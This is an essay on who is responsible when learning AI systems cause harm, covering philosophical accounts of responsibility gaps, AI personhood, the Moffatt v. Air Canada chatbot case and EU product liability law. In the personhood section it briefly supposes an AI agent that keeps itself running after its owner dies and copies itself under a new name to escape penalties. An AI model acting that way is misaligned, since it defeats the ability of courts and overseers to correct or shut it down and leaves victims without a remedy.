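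His remark about safer systems matters. He argues that tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for machines with fixed rules, and that most people wouldn't want to give up the benefits of machines that learn. If he is right, releasing a learning machine can be the correct decision. In that case nobody is to blame for the decision, but it is still unsettled who should pay when things go wrong. For example, a council that floods a farm to save a hospital has done the right thing but still owes the farmer money.

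Some philosophers see no great problem if nobody is to blame for certain accidents. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society may accept the same of AI if the risks are as low as technically feasible and fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because people don't yet agree on what reasonable precautions for AI would be. The reply is fair, but it gives people a reason to write the standards and doesn't show that nobody could meet or breach them.

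### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be lacking in a different way.

| Kind of responsibility | Example of a gap | Does the gap depend on learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame for a wrong | A car crash that no single person involved could have predicted | Partly, but large organisations produce such gaps without it |
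| Moral accountability: explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor who can't explain the diagnosis her software suggested | Often, because training makes networks hard to interpret |
| Public accountability: officials explaining decisions to citizens | Contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in American welfare software | No, because outsourcing and secrecy are enough |
| Active responsibility: working to prevent harm | A manager who thinks her product's effects on users are not her concern | No |

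Matthias was writing about culpability, and the responsibility gap he described existed before learning machines did. In a large company or government department, each person may contribute so little to a bad outcome that nobody seems to be at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A self-driving car increases the number of contributors, because its maker, its software suppliers, the drivers whose data trained it and the agencies that license it all affect what it does.

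The division is useful mainly because the gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its diagnoses would help in the doctor's case but not the manager's. The division doesn't refute Matthias on culpability, though, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take that gap seriously because people who design and run these systems have less incentive to make them safe if they can regularly escape blame. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to stay responsive to human reasons, which they call meaningful human control.

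### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. A person is answerable when others can properly ask her to explain and justify what she did. In his view, she is answerable for a harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault.

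Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. If the driver said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would insult the child's parents. They are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians still gives him a reason to answer the parents after the accident.

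In one of Kiener's AI cases, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither Carol nor Dan was careless. Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash, however many others contributed, and holds any testers, designers and regulators who contributed answerable in the same way.

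This counts against step 2 of Matthias's argument, because Carol had a duty to guard against crashes in general and didn't need to foresee this one. But whether it closes the responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility was missing. Matthias wrote that a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain herself when asked, or someone whom others may rightly resent or praise. Kiener accounts for the first kind of responsibility but doesn't settle whether anyone is responsible in the second sense. He replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. That is persuasive when nobody was careless, but it is less help to a passenger who needs money for a wheelchair as well as an explanation.

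Kiener admits that when hundreds of people are responsible, a victim can't question them all, and it would be unfair to pick out a few at random. He suggests that someone can volunteer to answer. Another solution is to choose people beforehand, since questioning someone about a risk isn't arbitrary if owning that risk is her job. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a measure that requires AI companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the most serious risks.

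Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, have turned Matthias's worry into a theorem. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the people and AI systems involved in an outcome:

- Anyone who bears responsibility must have contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody's share may exceed what she could predict.
- At least one participant must bear a substantial share.
- The shares must add up to the whole.

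They prove that no division of responsibility meets all four conditions when people and AI systems influence one another in a loop and the AI systems are autonomous enough. The threshold for autonomy is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, so it is 0.75 for a loop of four. Roughly, if autonomy leaves each of the four participants able to foresee less than a quarter of the outcome, the shares of responsibility they can be assigned add up to less than the whole.

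The theorem shows that some responsibility will go unassigned if people are responsible only for what they could have foreseen and responsibility comes in shares. Kiener rejects both assumptions. The law often makes people pay for harm they could not have foreseen, which contradicts the first assumption.

### Making the AI itself answer

A different remedy is to allow legal action against the AI itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. On this view, a society could make an AI system subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

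An AI agent might earn enough money to pay for its own servers, carry on for years after its owner dies, and then cause a loss. There would be nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem long ago. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, though nobody thinks the ship is guilty. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or cancel a registration it needs to trade.

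Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule, that every AI must have a human or corporate sponsor, and think it would fail, partly because owners could say they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. This isn't convincing, because a legislature that requires a sponsor can also make the sponsor pay regardless of foresight. Their other reason, that sponsors die or disappear, is stronger. But their own scheme needs an authority that can cut off an agent, and it could do the same to any agent that has lost its sponsor. Personhood would then matter mostly for agents too important to switch off, such as one that runs part of a payment system.

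Penalties are also unlikely to deter an AI. Taking its money affects its behaviour only if the behaviour depends on having money, and a model with fixed weights won't learn from the loss. An agent might copy itself under a new name, as dishonest directors close one company and open another. Still, seizing the money would compensate the victim, and shutting the agent down would protect other people.

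The main worry about AI personhood is that it would obscure human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that lawyers who propose "electronic personhood" may underestimate the importance of keeping people morally responsible for what AI does. Leibo and colleagues discuss a historical model that shows how this could happen. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a fund for doing business and was liable only up to the fund's value. If a company gave its AI agent £10,000 on those terms and the agent caused a loss of £200,000, the victim would bear £190,000 of it while the company kept its earlier profits. Compulsory insurance could prevent this, but the company would have an incentive to argue for a small fund.

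The worry that legal personhood for machines would shield people from liability is strongest when a company clearly owns and profits from the system, and weakest when there is no owner. Personhood need not shield anyone if it only gives victims another party to sue, just as arresting a ship doesn't release its owner from liability.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried a defence of this sort in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, and the airline refused the refund.

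Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

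The tribunal did not directly address learning. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the answer may have come from a script. But the tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed page, and by that reasoning it would hardly matter how the chatbot produced its answer. In a lawyer's commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the decision as a small extension of earlier law, which had dealt with automated tools that somebody programmed in advance.

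Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had thoroughly tested a machine-learning chatbot could argue that it had taken such care, and a customer who relied on a rare wrong answer might then lose. In such cases, negligence law can leave something like Matthias's gap. Lawmakers can close it by making companies liable without proof of fault.

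### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm that defective products cause, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to pass the national laws that put it into effect. Injured people normally sue under those laws, so if a country is late, they may have to rely on older rules temporarily.

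Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product goes on sale. The original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces, mentioned only an ability to "continue to learn after deployment". The final wording also covers products that gain features in other ways. The ability to learn does not by itself make a product defective or excuse a defect. A model that learned only before its release must meet the same general standard of safety.

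The directive addresses several of the excuses in Matthias's examples. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, as the maker of the lifts would argue. But it can't use this defence if the defect is due to software still within its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. Courts will have to decide whether this exception covers changes that a product learned by itself, though a defect caused by such changes would seem to be due to the software.

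Under the directive, if a victim shows that a defect is likely but can't prove it because the technology is too complicated, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive also eases the problem of many hands. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from one of them, and that company can then pursue the others.

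One defence resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Whether the defence covers a trained model will depend largely on what counts as the defect. Testing might well have revealed that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous answers, even though nobody could have discovered beforehand that it would give one particular dangerous answer to one particular customer.

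The directive also leaves out many losses, as the cases above illustrate.

| Case | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The lifts make an executive miss a meeting | No, because she lost only money |
| The robot dog injures a child | Yes, if the robot was defective |
| A cancer test wrongly alarms a patient | Only if the patient suffers injury, such as medically recognised psychological harm |
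| Air Canada's chatbot misleads a customer | No, because the customer lost only money |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same limit for AI agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's savings. The directive also concerns products on the market or in commercial use, so it may not help people harmed by an AI system that its developer is still testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have made this a current concern.

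The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens demanded a replacement. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, thought the EU's existing AI Act was enough. In the United States, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability. These politicians disagree about how much regulation is useful, but none of them proposes holding the machine responsible instead of its maker.

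### Animals and children

Long before there were computers, courts dealt with animals, which also learn and can't be fully predicted. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes a tiger's keeper pay for the harm it does, even if she was careful. A dog's keeper is generally liable without fault only if the harm came from a dangerous characteristic she knew about, such as a habit of attacking postmen. Many American states make a dog's owner pay even for a first bite. The law makes a tiger's keeper pay because tigers are unpredictable, so she can't use their unpredictability as a defence.

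The comparison with dogs suggests one way to divide liability for machines. The keeper of a dog is usually liable instead of the breeder, partly because the keeper decides where it goes and what it gets used to. The owner of a building with lifts that learn from its traffic is in a similar position. But the maker of a language model has far more influence than a breeder, since it chooses the training and can test the result thousands of times. It can also learn about every copy of the model from a dangerous answer given by one, while a dog's owner learns nothing about her own dog from another dog's bite. Once users have reported such an answer, the company is like a keeper who knows that the dog is a danger to postmen.

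Countries differ on who is liable when a child causes harm. German law exempts children under seven, and holds older children liable only if they understood enough to recognise their responsibility. German parents must pay unless they supervised the child properly or the harm would have happened anyway. French parents are generally liable even if they supervised well, while English parents are liable only for their own carelessness. Children learn in much the same way in all three countries, so how they learn can't determine who pays.

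Responsibility everywhere passes to children as they grow up, because they come to understand what they are doing and can eventually pay for the harm they cause. A dog also learns throughout its life, but its keeper remains liable for it. A company that says its model learned the harmful behaviour by itself has so far described something like the dog. To be excused as an adult's parents are, the company would have to show that the model meets the conditions for being a responsible agent and that the victim can recover compensation from it.
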